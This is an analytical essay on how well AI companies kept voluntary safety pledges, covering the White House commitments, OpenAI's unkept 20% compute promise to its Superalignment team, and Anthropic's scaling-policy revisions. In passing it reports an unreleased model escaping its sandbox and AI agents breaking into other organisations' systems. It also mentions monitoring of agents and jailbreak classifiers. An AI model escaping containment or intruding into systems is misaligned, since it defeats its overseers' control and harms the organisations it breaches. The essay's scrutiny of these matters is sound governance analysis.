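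The six highest scorers all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for companies building advanced AI. They averaged 74%, compared with about 40% for the other ten. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, which gave companies such as Amazon and Anthropic two points for information sharing because they were members. But those two points, out of 30, account for only about seven percentage points of a gap of more than 30.

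### What a score based on disclosure can miss

A company may protect its weights well but not publish how, because the details could help a thief. It would score zero under this method, the same as a company that did nothing. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and note that only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, included a promise to disclose anything.

They justify using disclosure for the other seven by noting that the companies made their promises publicly and had spoken in favour of transparency. Earning public trust was also one of the commitments' three stated aims. On model weights, they add that at least one company satisfied each indicator, which suggests others could reveal more without weakening their security.

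This is a good reason to expect more disclosure, but a missing document still isn't evidence of a broken promise. The 17% for model weights is better understood as a measure of how much outsiders could confirm. The seven indicators for public reporting are a more direct test, because the companies had promised to publish. Companies averaged about 64% on those indicators.

The opposite error is also possible, and OpenAI may be an example. It got all three points for red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave or reveal dangerous abilities. Yet Transformer cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed through its internal testing of GPT-4o, released in 2024, in one week. A whistleblower told the newspaper that staff planned the launch party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch". This one insider could be mistaken, but the scoring rules excluded the account either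 way. A company could get full marks for red-teaming even if it had set the release date before testing began.

Companies also got points for duties that did not apply to them. Anthropic made no models that generate sound or images, so it automatically received all four points for watermarking. Without the watermarking indicators, its score would fall from 80% to 77%. Meta received a point for protecting children because it has partnerships with child safety organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

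Every indicator also counted equally, so a company gained as much by describing its model's appropriate uses as by testing it for all the dangers the commitments listed. Public reporting accounted for seven of the 30 points and red-teaming for three. The indicator most relevant to release decisions was whether a company gave its trust and safety team enough resources or the authority to deal with risks. OpenAI and Anthropic had the two highest overall scores but got zero on this indicator. Only Google and Inflection got the point, in part for making safety assessments a step before launch.

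The scores also can't show whether the commitments changed what companies did, because nobody had scored the same companies before they signed. Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories of future pledges publish a report after about six months, stating what they did to fulfill each promise and what they would have done anyway. They praise an Anthropic web page that lists the company's commitments beside the actions it has taken, but note that such a list doesn't prove the actions were sufficient.

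### The Seoul commitments of 2024

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a government summit in Seoul. Nine of them had also signed the White House commitments. The other seven included xAI, France's Mistral, South Korea's Samsung and Naver, and China's Zhipu, making the group much more international. The commitments aimed to improve risk management, increase accountability and give outsiders enough transparency.

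The companies also promised to publish policies explaining how they would assess risks and at what thresholds they would act. The deadline was the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. This promise was easier to check than most of the 2023 commitments because it required a specific document by a specific date. However, Wang and colleagues did not score the Seoul commitments, so their study does not show how many signatories met the deadline. A count would also reveal little about the quality of the policies, since a company could publish on time and set thresholds that never affected a release.

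### Three agreements in late 2026

Companies made three more sets of promises in the last months of 2026, after AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems that summer. The White House accord of 29 September has four layers of controls and audits. It explicitly covers training as well as deployment, unlike the 2023 commitment to test before release.

In other respects the accord is narrower. In the text quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, the auditors report to the board committee, and no clause requires anyone to publish their findings. The quoted text also doesn't mention protecting model weights, the 2023 commitment with the lowest average score. Wang and colleagues might find very little to score if they assessed the accord using public documents.

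President Macron of France hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that ten companies signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed too, but Google, Meta, the United States and China did not. The companies promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing but did not agree on a shared limit on acceptable risk.

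The Dumfries House Principles of 4 December came from the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, after King Charles III had brought AI executives together in Scotland. The companies helped to draft the principles, but it is unclear whether any signed them. Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026) reported that the companies had agreed to the principles but that none had formally signed, while LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, called the companies signatories. Both cited the BBC.

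Some of the ten principles address larger questions than the accord does. One is that decisions to kill or convict someone must remain human. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) quotes another, that developers and deployers "should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". But the foundation's launch text, in IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026), says the aim is "not to prescribe a regulatory system".

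| | White House accord | Paris Call | Dumfries House Principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | None at signing; first dates set in December | None reported | None reported |
| Measurable duty | Form a team, hire an auditor, designate a board committee | Have a shutdown mechanism and accept outside testing | General principles only |
| Outside check | An auditor or evaluator working with each company | Outside testing | None reported |
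| Penalty | None | None reported | None |

The accord has the clearest duties of the three, but most concern how a company is organised. An outsider could confirm that a board committee exists without learning whether it has ever delayed a model. A shutdown mechanism would be more directly useful in an emergency, but a company could install one without changing its training or release plans. Under the Dumfries principles, red lines on biological weapons and self-replicating AI should require international agreement, which leaves governments to set the actual limits.

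### Supporters and critics

Supporters mostly presented the agreements as a beginning. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said of the accord that "this is a start" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the accord balanced regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety (*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*). At the Dumfries launch, John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, welcomed the principles but said engineers still had to put them into practice, with clear accountability at each stage of a system's life.

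National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* makes a more detailed case for outside audits. Banks and public companies already use them, on the principle that managers should not be the only judges of their own controls. AI companies also know things about their systems that regulators do not. Detailed technical rules could soon become obsolete, while an auditor with good access could adapt more quickly. The article nevertheless stresses that the accord puts no government agency in charge of compliance.

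Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, objected that the accord lets companies "define what counts as safety", according to MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026). The accord's wording supports her, because the auditor assesses whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what the controls are intended to do. If a company's main control were a weekly review of 100 conversations with its model, an auditor could truthfully report that staff completed the review every week, even if finding a serious problem would take 100,000 conversations. This would be the gap between means and ends that Bromley and Powell described.

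The French safety group CeSIA similarly complained that the Paris Call had no effective means of enforcement. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, went further, arguing that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm to Americans.

The AI Central newsletter article *Incumbent Advantage* contends that every signatory of the accord already had all four layers, and that the companies had spent September publicly asking for stricter measures than the ones they signed. Its explanation is that Congress may later turn the accord into law, which would suit companies that already comply and burden smaller rivals that don't. AP reported more cautiously that the companies were already taking some of the steps in some form or had promised them before. Where that is true, signing added little to their existing practices and promises.

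Some companies may also have signed weaker terms than they asked for because the alternative was no agreement. Trump, a party to the accord, opposed federal legislation on AI, and Duball describes the agreement as a stopgap while Congress remained deadlocked. The wording alone can't show which companies, if any, faced that choice, or who removed what during the drafting.

The accord could still weaken demand for a law, whatever the signatories intended. Industry-wide programmes had that effect in the experiments by Malhotra, Monin and Tomz. Zuckerberg welcomed the accord, saying that the leaders of "every major American lab" had committed to it and that this should give people more confidence in the technology.

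### What has happened since the signing

Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that a White House task force took charge of the accord and adopted its charter in mid-October. On 3 December, its members met representatives of all six companies and agreed on the first deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the terms from the White House's statement. Each company agreed that by 31 December 2026 it would form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting its controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it would have minimum internal standards for those controls.

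The companies made a weaker promise about their boards, saying only that they "will aim to" have the independent committee meet by 31 January to review compliance. The order of the deadlines is also odd, because a company could hire its auditor a month before it had minimum standards to audit against. Anthropic may be able to meet the auditor deadline with an existing arrangement, since METR's staff were working inside the company before the meeting, but other signatories may have more to do. If every company had all four layers in September, as AI Central contends, it is unclear why they needed deadlines for forming teams and hiring auditors.

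These deadlines make the accord easier to check than it was at signing, if the companies say which auditor they hired and what the auditor may examine. LaCasse called the deadlines binding but said nobody knows what consequences, if any, a company would face for missing one.

The British government has a longer timetable. Freedom Bunker reported that Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants world leaders to ratify a global AI agreement at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027. Frontier companies will probably have released several more generations of models by then.

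## OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing power

In July 2023, the month it signed the White House commitments, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI system smarter than all humans combined. Separately from those commitments, it promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years", according to *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024). Compute means computing power, which comes mainly from the specialised chips that train and run AI models.

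A promise of computing power is meaningful because a chip running alignment experiments can't train the next product at the same time. A company that cared little about alignment would be reluctant to keep such a promise, but it could easily make one, because it gives up nothing until it hands over the chips. In May 2024, ten months after announcing the team that was to receive the computing power, OpenAI disbanded it.

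### What the wording left open

In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date", so the promised amount would not grow with the company's total. If the chips OpenAI had secured by then could do 100 units of work a year, the promised share would be 20 units. If the total later grew tenfold, to 1,000 units, that share would be only 2% of it. Someone who remembered the promise as "20% of OpenAI's computing power" would expect 200 units.

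OpenAI stated this limit openly, but short versions of the promise, such as the headline of Kahn's article, tend to leave it out. The word "secured" is less clear, because it could include chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. Since the promise was for a share of a fixed amount of computing power, it would become easier to keep as OpenAI grew, so rapid growth would be a poor excuse for breaking it.

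The schedule was just as uncertain. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether to expect 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% at first with most of the total in the fourth year. The table uses invented numbers to apply these readings to a company whose computing power grows from 100 to 1,000 units over four years.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Four-year total |
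|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computing power | 100 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,800 |
| 20% of the original stock every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 (4.4%) |
| 5% of the original stock every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 (1.1%) |
| 1% for three years, then 17% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 (1.1%) |

In the first year, the only one in which the team existed, OpenAI would have owed it 20 units, 5 units or 1 unit, depending on how the promise is read. A team that received 4 units would have received a fifth of what it was owed on the most generous reading and four times what it was owed on the least generous. The four years run until July 2027, so OpenAI could in theory still deliver most of the promised amount to other alignment researchers, although not to the team it created for the purpose.

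The promise also depended on what counted as alignment work. A narrow definition would cover only research on controlling systems more capable than people. A broad one might include training a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests or testing a model before release, which a company needs to do anyway to sell its product. When the team closed, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, described an approach that emphasized testing models under development much more than theoretical work on future ones. Under the broad definition, OpenAI could count that testing towards its 20%.

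In July 2026, OpenAI merged safety and research under a new vice-president as its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). The merger could bring safety researchers closer to the people building models, but it may also make it harder to say which experiments count as safety work.

An outsider checking the promise would have needed to know how much computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023 and how much the team then used. According to Kahn's source, the team had no clear metric for the 20%, so even its members could not calculate the share with confidence.

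### What the team received

Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn anonymously that it never received anything close to 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Instead it got a much smaller amount through the company's regular budget, which executives reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity between budget meetings, but executives routinely rejected the team's requests. Kahn's sources said that Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and that chief technology officer Mira Murati was among those who made the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

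The team still produced some research, including a December 2023 paper on experiments in which a less powerful AI model controlled a more powerful one. One source said the shortage of chips had kept the team from pursuing more ambitious ideas.

Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI cofounder Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024, two days after Sutskever left. In public posts, he wrote that "sometimes we were struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs in the company.

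These public statements establish that OpenAI made the promise and that one of the team's leaders complained of a shortage, but not how large the shortage was. For its size, Kahn relied on the unnamed sources and cited no budget or record of chip use. Those sources had something to lose by talking, since OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to take back former employees' vested equity if they criticised the company. Altman said that OpenAI had never done so and was changing the agreements. But people close to a team that has just lost its funding and its leaders may judge the executives responsible too harshly.

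Altman and Brockman publicly thanked Leike in a reply and wrote that OpenAI had to keep improving its safety work as the stakes rose with each new model. In the passages Kahn quotes, they neither dispute the shortage nor mention the 20%.

### OpenAI's figures from 2026

Two years later, OpenAI again described its commitment to safety in terms of computing power. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company paused some frontier training and shifted resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI also said that year that it had moved 5% to 10% of its computing power from training new models to safety work, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen, discussed the shift with MIT Technology Review.

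The 5% to 10% could refer to all of OpenAI's computing power or only to the part it had been using to train models. Suppose a company has 1,000 units and uses half of them for training. It would have moved 50 to 100 units to safety on the first reading and 25 to 50 on the second. Both amounts are larger than the 20 units that the 2023 pledge would represent if computing power had grown tenfold since then, so 5% to 10% now could easily mean more chips than the 20% pledged in 2023. But the figure measures only a change, so a company that raised its safety share from 1% to 6% could report the same shift as one that went from 15% to 20%.

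The schedule is less of a problem, because OpenAI was describing a transfer it had already made, which it could reverse but not postpone until the fourth year. Lending chips to safety researchers also takes less computing power away from other work while a training run is on hold, since some of those chips might otherwise sit idle. The transfer would be better evidence of commitment if it outlasted the pause.

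"Safety work" is a broader category than the 2023 team's research on controlling superintelligence. It could include monitoring the company's own AI agents, for which OpenAI gave a separate figure. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reported that figure in August 2026. The 2023 pledge was also for 20%, but of a different total. *Will Anthropic slow down* (Heath, 2026) explains that monitoring added roughly 20% to the inference (the running of trained models) that OpenAI was monitoring, not to all of its internal inference. If a company used 1,000 units for internal inference and monitored 300 of them, the monitoring would take another 60 units, or 6% of the original 1,000.

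Heath nevertheless calls it "a substantial compute tax", and OpenAI would have to keep devoting that computing power to monitoring for as long as the monitoring continued. But adding it to the 5% to 10% could count the same chips twice if OpenAI classed monitoring as safety work in both figures.

*OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports a claim about an even broader category, "long-term, foundational research". Ten current and former employees said that OpenAI had moved resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT. Chen rejected this description, saying that foundational research still made up most of the company's computing power and investment. Both accounts could be true if foundational research includes work on better language models. Safety research could make up a large share of this category or almost none.

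Outsiders had somewhat better access in 2026 than in 2023, but not for checking how OpenAI allocated its computing power. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that OpenAI ran a pilot in which researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, assessed its safety systems from inside the company. METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share. An evaluator can judge whether monitoring works without seeing how the company divides its chips among teams, so auditing the 5% to 10% would also require access to budgets and usage records.

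Anthropic said that dozens of engineers had moved to safety and related teams while it delayed pretraining, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026).

### Symbolic from the start, or defeated later?

Besides announcing the promise in 2023, OpenAI put a cofounder in charge of a team that hired researchers and produced a paper. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) also suggests that some of the company's senior researchers were worried at the time. Jakub Pachocki, now OpenAI's chief scientist, recalls a night in mid-2023 when early results convinced him and a colleague that they would see machines meaningfully smarter than themselves in their lifetime. They wondered how to alert people to the significance of this. He was writing three years later, and his account is little evidence of what the executives who controlled the chips intended. The results he describes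 also gave OpenAI a promising new kind of model to train, which was another use for those chips.

In November 2023 the board fired Altman, with Sutskever voting in favour. After the staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever and several other directors left the board. Sutskever never came back to work. Five of Kahn's sources said that the team's access to computing power then got worse, because it had lost the only person with enough influence to argue for its share.

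Another source disputed the timing and said the shortage had existed from the beginning. The two accounts are mostly compatible, since a problem that "worsened" in November must have existed before then. During the team's first four months, Sutskever was still on the board and working at the company, yet the team didn't receive anything close to 20%. His loss of standing may explain why the shortage got worse, but not why the company hadn't set a clear metric in July.

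Other OpenAI teams have also had trouble getting chips, so refusing alignment researchers' requests does not in itself show hostility to safety. The Irish Times reported that researchers had to apply to top executives for computing credits, and that those working on anything other than large language models often got too little or nothing. Teams working on image and video models also felt neglected. Executives may have treated alignment as one more project competing with the main product. But OpenAI had publicly promised alignment researchers a share of its computing power, which should have protected them from this competition.

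Altman's later remarks are consistent with the team's kind of research being a low priority, but they don't show what he intended in July 2023. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*, he told The New Yorker that his "vibes don't really fit" with much traditional AI safety work. He also defended changing his mind in a field where things change quickly.

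On this evidence, the people who led the team probably meant the promise, but the executives who controlled the chips never turned it into a budget. This fits the bargaining explanation, since the team won a public promise but not the chips. Deliberate deception is possible, but the evidence for it is weaker. If Kahn's sources are right, the promise was largely symbolic in practice, because OpenAI got credit for pledging 20% of its computing power and delivered a much smaller share.

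Westphal and Zajac could measure broken buyback plans because companies reported how many shares they had authorised and how many they bought. A similar measurement for OpenAI would start with how much computing power it had secured as of July 2023, including chips on order, and how much the team used each quarter until May 2024. These figures would show how much of the promise OpenAI kept under each possible schedule.

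Planning documents from before the announcement would be better evidence of intent. If the people who managed the chips had worked out where the 20% would come from, and later budgets cut it, the promise was probably sincere. If nobody had asked them, or they had warned that the company could not spare the chips and executives announced the figure anyway, the promise would look symbolic from the start. The log of flex requests could help distinguish a general shortage from a decision about alignment by showing how often executives refused this team compared with teams that had no public promise.

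## Promises to stop at a danger threshold, and their revision

In threshold policies, companies promise to apply specified safeguards, or to halt, if a model reaches specified dangerous capabilities. Such promises can take longer to test than a promise of computing power, which can fall short within months, as OpenAI's alignment team found.

METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first such policy that September. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine had set conditions for halting a model's deployment, and eight for halting its development. Amazon and xAI, for example, would hold back a release in some circumstances but set no conditions for halting development, and Cohere set no conditions for halting either.

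### How a threshold policy works

Anthropic's policy is the best one to follow through, because one of its thresholds has already led the company to add safeguards. The threshold is called CBRN-3, after chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, the process had five steps:

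1. Anthropic checks whether a model is notably more capable than the last one it tested thoroughly. The trigger is a fourfold rise in "effective compute", which combines computing power with the efficiency of training methods, or six months of accumulated improvements such as fine-tuning.
2. If so, Anthropic tests whether the model falls clearly short of the threshold. If it cannot show this, it must act as though the model had crossed.
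3. The model then needs stronger safeguards, known as AI Safety Level 3 or ASL-3. They must withstand persistent attempts to misuse the model and protect its weights from thieves who don't work for a state.
4. Anthropic assesses whether its safeguards meet that standard, and checks that the model does not need the next level up.
5. If the safeguards are not ready, Anthropic must promptly bring the risk down to an acceptable level by other means. Otherwise it may not train or deploy the model.

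The second step puts the burden of proof on the company. For example, if a model answers most biology questions correctly but nobody knows whether its answers would help a novice in a laboratory, that uncertainty is enough to require the safeguards.

Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a staff member called the Responsible Scaling Officer approves development and deployment decisions based on the company's risk assessments. That officer and the chief executive also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The people who would have to order a halt can therefore also propose a policy change that would make the halt unnecessary.

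### The safeguards of May 2025

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards for the relevant models in May 2025. When it announced version 3.0 in February 2026, the company explained that some models had clearly approached its thresholds but its tests could not establish whether they had passed them, so it applied the safeguards to them as a precaution (Anthropic, 2026). It has since supported a long laboratory trial on biological risk, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

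The main new protection against misuse was a set of classifiers, AI models that screen users' requests and the main model's answers and block dangerous material. In plans published in October 2024, Anthropic had described three further layers: access controls, slower and more detailed monitoring of conversations, and a procedure for fixing newly discovered jailbreaks. For security, it planned to require a second person's approval for access to the weights and to plant fake weights as bait for intruders.

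All this takes staff time, and screening conversations uses computing power. Anthropic has called the cost to its operations "reasonable" without giving a figure. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, reports that Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, has stressed how much effort the safeguards took. A company that wanted to avoid the effort could have used the ambiguous test results to declare its model below the threshold.

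The policy changed what Anthropic deployed, which is good evidence that it was substantive at this level of cost. Anthropic might have built some of these safeguards without a policy, since some other companies have introduced similar classifiers. But Anthropic credits the policy with requiring safeguards before a launch, which would have helped its safety staff in an argument about a release date.

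Anthropic also narrowed its ASL-3 security standard shortly before first applying it. The standard already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. At that time, its policy still placed every existing model at the lower level, ASL-2. Anthropic activated ASL-3 within 17 days of the amendment.

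Anthropic argued that the danger at CBRN-3 comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that they are more likely to get access through a jailbreak that works on every question than through theft. It also argued that few employees could steal the weights. This reasoning holds up fairly well for a thief who keeps the model for a small group, but it is weaker for an employee who leaks the weights publicly, since anyone with suitable hardware could then run the model without the classifiers. The timing suggests that Anthropic changed the standard partly because it could not yet meet the old one. It doesn't prove this, because a company would also be most likely to notice a badly drafted rule when preparing to apply it.

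### How Anthropic's promise to pause became conditional

In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its response to a British government initiative, Anthropic said it was adopting its 2023 policy unilaterally. It described the commitment to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its models outgrew its safety procedures as perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

Williams and Freund explain that even the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer heading for imminent global catastrophe. The second version, of October 2024, made the exception much broader. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. It would also press the American government to act. The condition was in a footnote, but it made Anthropic's promise depend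 on what its competitors did.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the general promise. Anthropic now separates what it will do whatever its rivals do, such as keeping the ASL-3 safeguards, from what it recommends for the whole industry. Security strong enough to stop most state-backed thieves has moved into the recommendations. Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams:

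- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that strong argument. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

Neither promise applies in a close race, like the one Amodei describes, if at least one competitor is careless. In the second situation, Anthropic would no longer be bound by its promise if even one other company had a highly capable model and poor safeguards.

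Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it can still stop voluntarily. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it adds that it would "strongly consider" a pause outside the listed cases. As far as the published conditions show, its later decision to postpone a training run was voluntary, since starting on time would not have violated them.

### When the rules changed

Several of Anthropic's revisions came shortly before a model reached, or might have reached, the rule in question.

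| Date | Revision | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| 15 October 2024 | Full testing every six months instead of every three | Anthropic's latest round of tests had finished three days late |
| 31 March 2025 | No more duty to define tests for the next safety level before building models at the current one | ASL-3 applied for the first time within two months |
| 14 May 2025 | Security standard excludes more insiders | ASL-3 applied within 17 days |
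| 24 February 2026 | General promise to pause removed, and the nearest threshold for automated AI research replaced | Two weeks after Anthropic wrote that this threshold was getting hard to rule out |
| 26 May 2026 | New definition of the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | Anthropic released its Fable 5 model to the public in June |

The October 2024 change has an innocent explanation. Anthropic said that testing every three months had led teams to rush. The company itself disclosed the missed deadline, along with other lapses, and the three-day delay is unlikely to have made a model dangerous.

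The February 2026 change matters more. The old threshold, AI R&D-4, was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. On 10 February Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like. Version 3.0 then replaced the threshold with a much higher one, the ability to compress two years of AI progress into one.

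Crossing AI R&D-4 would not necessarily have forced a pause. Anthropic would have needed ASL-3 security, which it already had for relevant models, and a written case that it had reduced the risk from models pursuing their own goals to an acceptable level. It had just published a report on sabotage risks from Opus 4.6, which included some of what that case would have needed. The revision eased Anthropic's obligations more at the next threshold up, where the old policy had required security against state-level thieves.

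Anthropic's revision made the biological threshold easier to reach in one way and harder in another. Under version 3.0, a model had to "significantly help" an expert-backed team make weapons far more destructive than the Covid-19 pandemic. Under the revised wording, the weapons need only be comparable to the pandemic, but the model must also be able to replace one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists, which is harder than giving significant help. The dates alone don't show whether Fable 5 would have crossed the earlier threshold.

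In July 2026 Anthropic revised the research threshold again, partly to settle how to treat AI tools that only offset a slowdown. Suppose effective compute would grow threefold in a year without AI tools but grows ninefold with them. Ninefold growth equals two successive threefold increases, so the tools have doubled the rate of progress in Anthropic's sense. But this doesn't cross the threshold if effective compute also grew ninefold in earlier years, because Anthropic intends the threshold to detect runaway acceleration, not progress continuing at its old pace. A model that could replace all of the company's researchers at a competitive cost would still cross the threshold.

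Some revisions made the policy stricter. Anthropic added thresholds in October 2024 and March 2025, and in April 2026 it let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers. Amodei later set another restriction, a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve its successors. Since May 2025, however, most additions to the policy have concerned reporting and oversight, while the largest reductions have been to the security Anthropic must have and the conditions under which it must stop.

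### How the Future of Life Institute graded nine companies

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, reported a wider retreat in its July 2026 *AI Safety Index*. The index grades companies on 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to governance. The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June, mostly from public documents, and sent each company a survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai replied.

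Seven outside experts then graded the areas within their expertise, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades for each area, then averaged the six areas to get an overall score on a scale where an A is worth 4.0.

| Company | Overall grade | Score | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ |
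| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

The grades are expert opinions about disclosed information. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify individual claims and has trouble distinguishing poor transparency from poor practice, the same difficulty Wang and colleagues had with the White House commitments. The institute also has its own aims. It says it wants to put reputational pressure on companies, and its indicators include whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence and whether it answered the institute's survey.

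Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports the finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally as they approached their red lines. Yet these four also got the highest grades for their safety frameworks. Companies such as Mistral and DeepSeek had published no framework, so they had no such pledge to weaken. The number of broken pledges is therefore a poor guide to which company is most careful.

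### Did the four companies promise to stop?

The institute's wording makes the companies' promise sound simpler than it was. Under the policies, a company had to stop only if a model reached a threshold and the required safeguards were not ready.

| Company | Earlier promise | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pause scaling or delay deployment whenever safeguards fall behind (2023) | Delay promised in two situations that depend on competitors (February 2026) |
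| OpenAI | After safeguards, deploy only models rated "medium" risk or lower, and continue developing only those rated "high" or lower (2023) | May adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (April 2025) |
| Google DeepMind | Conditions for halting deployment and development (listed by METR in December 2025) | Weakened or voided by June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute |
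| Meta | Stop development if a model reaches the critical threshold and Meta cannot reduce the risk (quoted by METR in December 2025) | Weakened or voided by June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute |

The finding is correct for Anthropic, although a footnote had made the promise conditional for 16 months. Anthropic changed both how visible the condition was and which safeguards it starts from. The second version required it to keep strong safeguards unless a careless competitor gave it a reason to lower them. It starts from weaker safeguards under the third version, and must strengthen them only if it has a clear lead or its competitors strengthen theirs too.

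OpenAI kept its rule against deploying a model with "High" capabilities until it had sufficiently reduced the risk. For a model with "Critical" capabilities, it also requires safeguards during development. The April 2025 clause on rivals weakened these requirements by making them adjustable, but did not void them. The timing was convenient for OpenAI, which had already reported, in a passage that METR quotes, that some models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. There is a separate dispute over whether OpenAI followed its framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026.

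The evidence on Google DeepMind and Meta is less clear. In December 2025 METR still listed both companies among those with conditions for halting deployment and development. Either they changed their policies in the next five months, or the Future of Life Institute counted softer wording as a revision while METR still regarded it as a condition. In its short list of recommendations, the institute asks Google DeepMind to reverse its "backsliding" on pauses. Its recommendations for Meta don't mention pauses and concentrate on measurable thresholds, auditing and whistleblower protection.

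Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and one of the reviewers, went further in a statement published by the Future of Life Institute, writing that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". Anthropic's policy does allow this, because the company could publish a report of unacceptable risk across the industry and still release a model. But allowing such a release is different from planning one, and Anthropic says it aims to keep its models' benefits to the world greater than their harms.

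### The argument from competition

Anthropic's main defence is that the danger depends on what every frontier developer does. It argues that if it paused while others continued with weaker safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. In version 3.0 Anthropic conceded that "this situation has not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

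A pause would backfire if it increased the risk from competitors by more than it reduced the risk from the company that paused. Suppose Anthropic's models add one percentage point to the yearly chance of a catastrophe and a careless rival's add four. A pause removes Anthropic's point, but its customers and researchers might move to the rival and help it advance faster. If this adds half a point to the rival's share, the total risk falls from five points to four and a half, but if it adds two points, the total rises to six. Anthropic has not published an estimate of this effect, which would be very hard to make.

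A pause could also influence people outside the race. Williams and Freund point out that stopping would credibly signal that Anthropic believed the danger was serious, and might persuade others to act. Stating the same conclusion in a risk report that justified a release would attract much less attention. This benefit is also uncertain, but the argument from competition needs to account for it.

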